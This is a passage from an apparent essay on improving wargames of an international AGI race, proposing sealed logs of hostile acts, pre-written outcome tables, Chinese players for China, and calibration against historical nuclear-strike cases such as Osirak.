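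Some of the remedies are easy to apply. The organisers should decide before play which acts count as escalation, and keep a sealed log of every hostile act, including secret ones. The log should record which side was ahead when the team planned the act and when it carried it out. Each team should also write down what it believed the other side had already done, since the carrier episode shows that two teams' logs can differ even when both teams record events honestly. The organisers should also count turns in which nobody attacks.

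The rules must let both sides attack, and the game must continue long enough after somebody builds AGI to show what a state with a monopoly does. The score should include what each country loses in a war. The odds that an attack succeeds should come from a table written before the game, because Tecott warns that the people who judge results can steer a game toward the result they want, sometimes to teach a lesson. Half the groups should play with a table that makes sabotage difficult, and the other half with one that makes it easier. If the countries that are behind strike first under both tables, the designers' guess about how difficult sabotage is isn't producing the result.

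At least some games should have Chinese participants play China, preferably people who have worked in government, so that researchers can compare the results with those of games in which Americans play China. Such players are hard to find, and Chinese officials may well not be allowed to say what they really think in front of Americans. Even so, Swaine's project shows that such a simulation is possible.

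Organisers could also use Green's method to estimate how far their game exaggerates. They could rewrite the nuclear cases in the table as crises between invented states and let people play both sides. If players bomb the programme in the 1964 and 1969 cases as readily as in the 1981 case, the game overstates attacks, and the organisers can measure roughly by how much. They could then run the AI race under the same rules. Green estimated that describing a conflict and running ten role-plays of it would take about 50 hours of expert time, so six cases would take about 300 hours, though longer games would take more.

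Experts, however, may recognise the historical cases. Green had to discard an answer from a game theorist who recognised the artists' protest, and almost any security official would recognise Osirak. Students might not, but they seem to escalate more than officials. Six cases are also too few to show which of two good game designs is better, though they would be enough to identify a game in which the laggard attacks whatever the circumstances.
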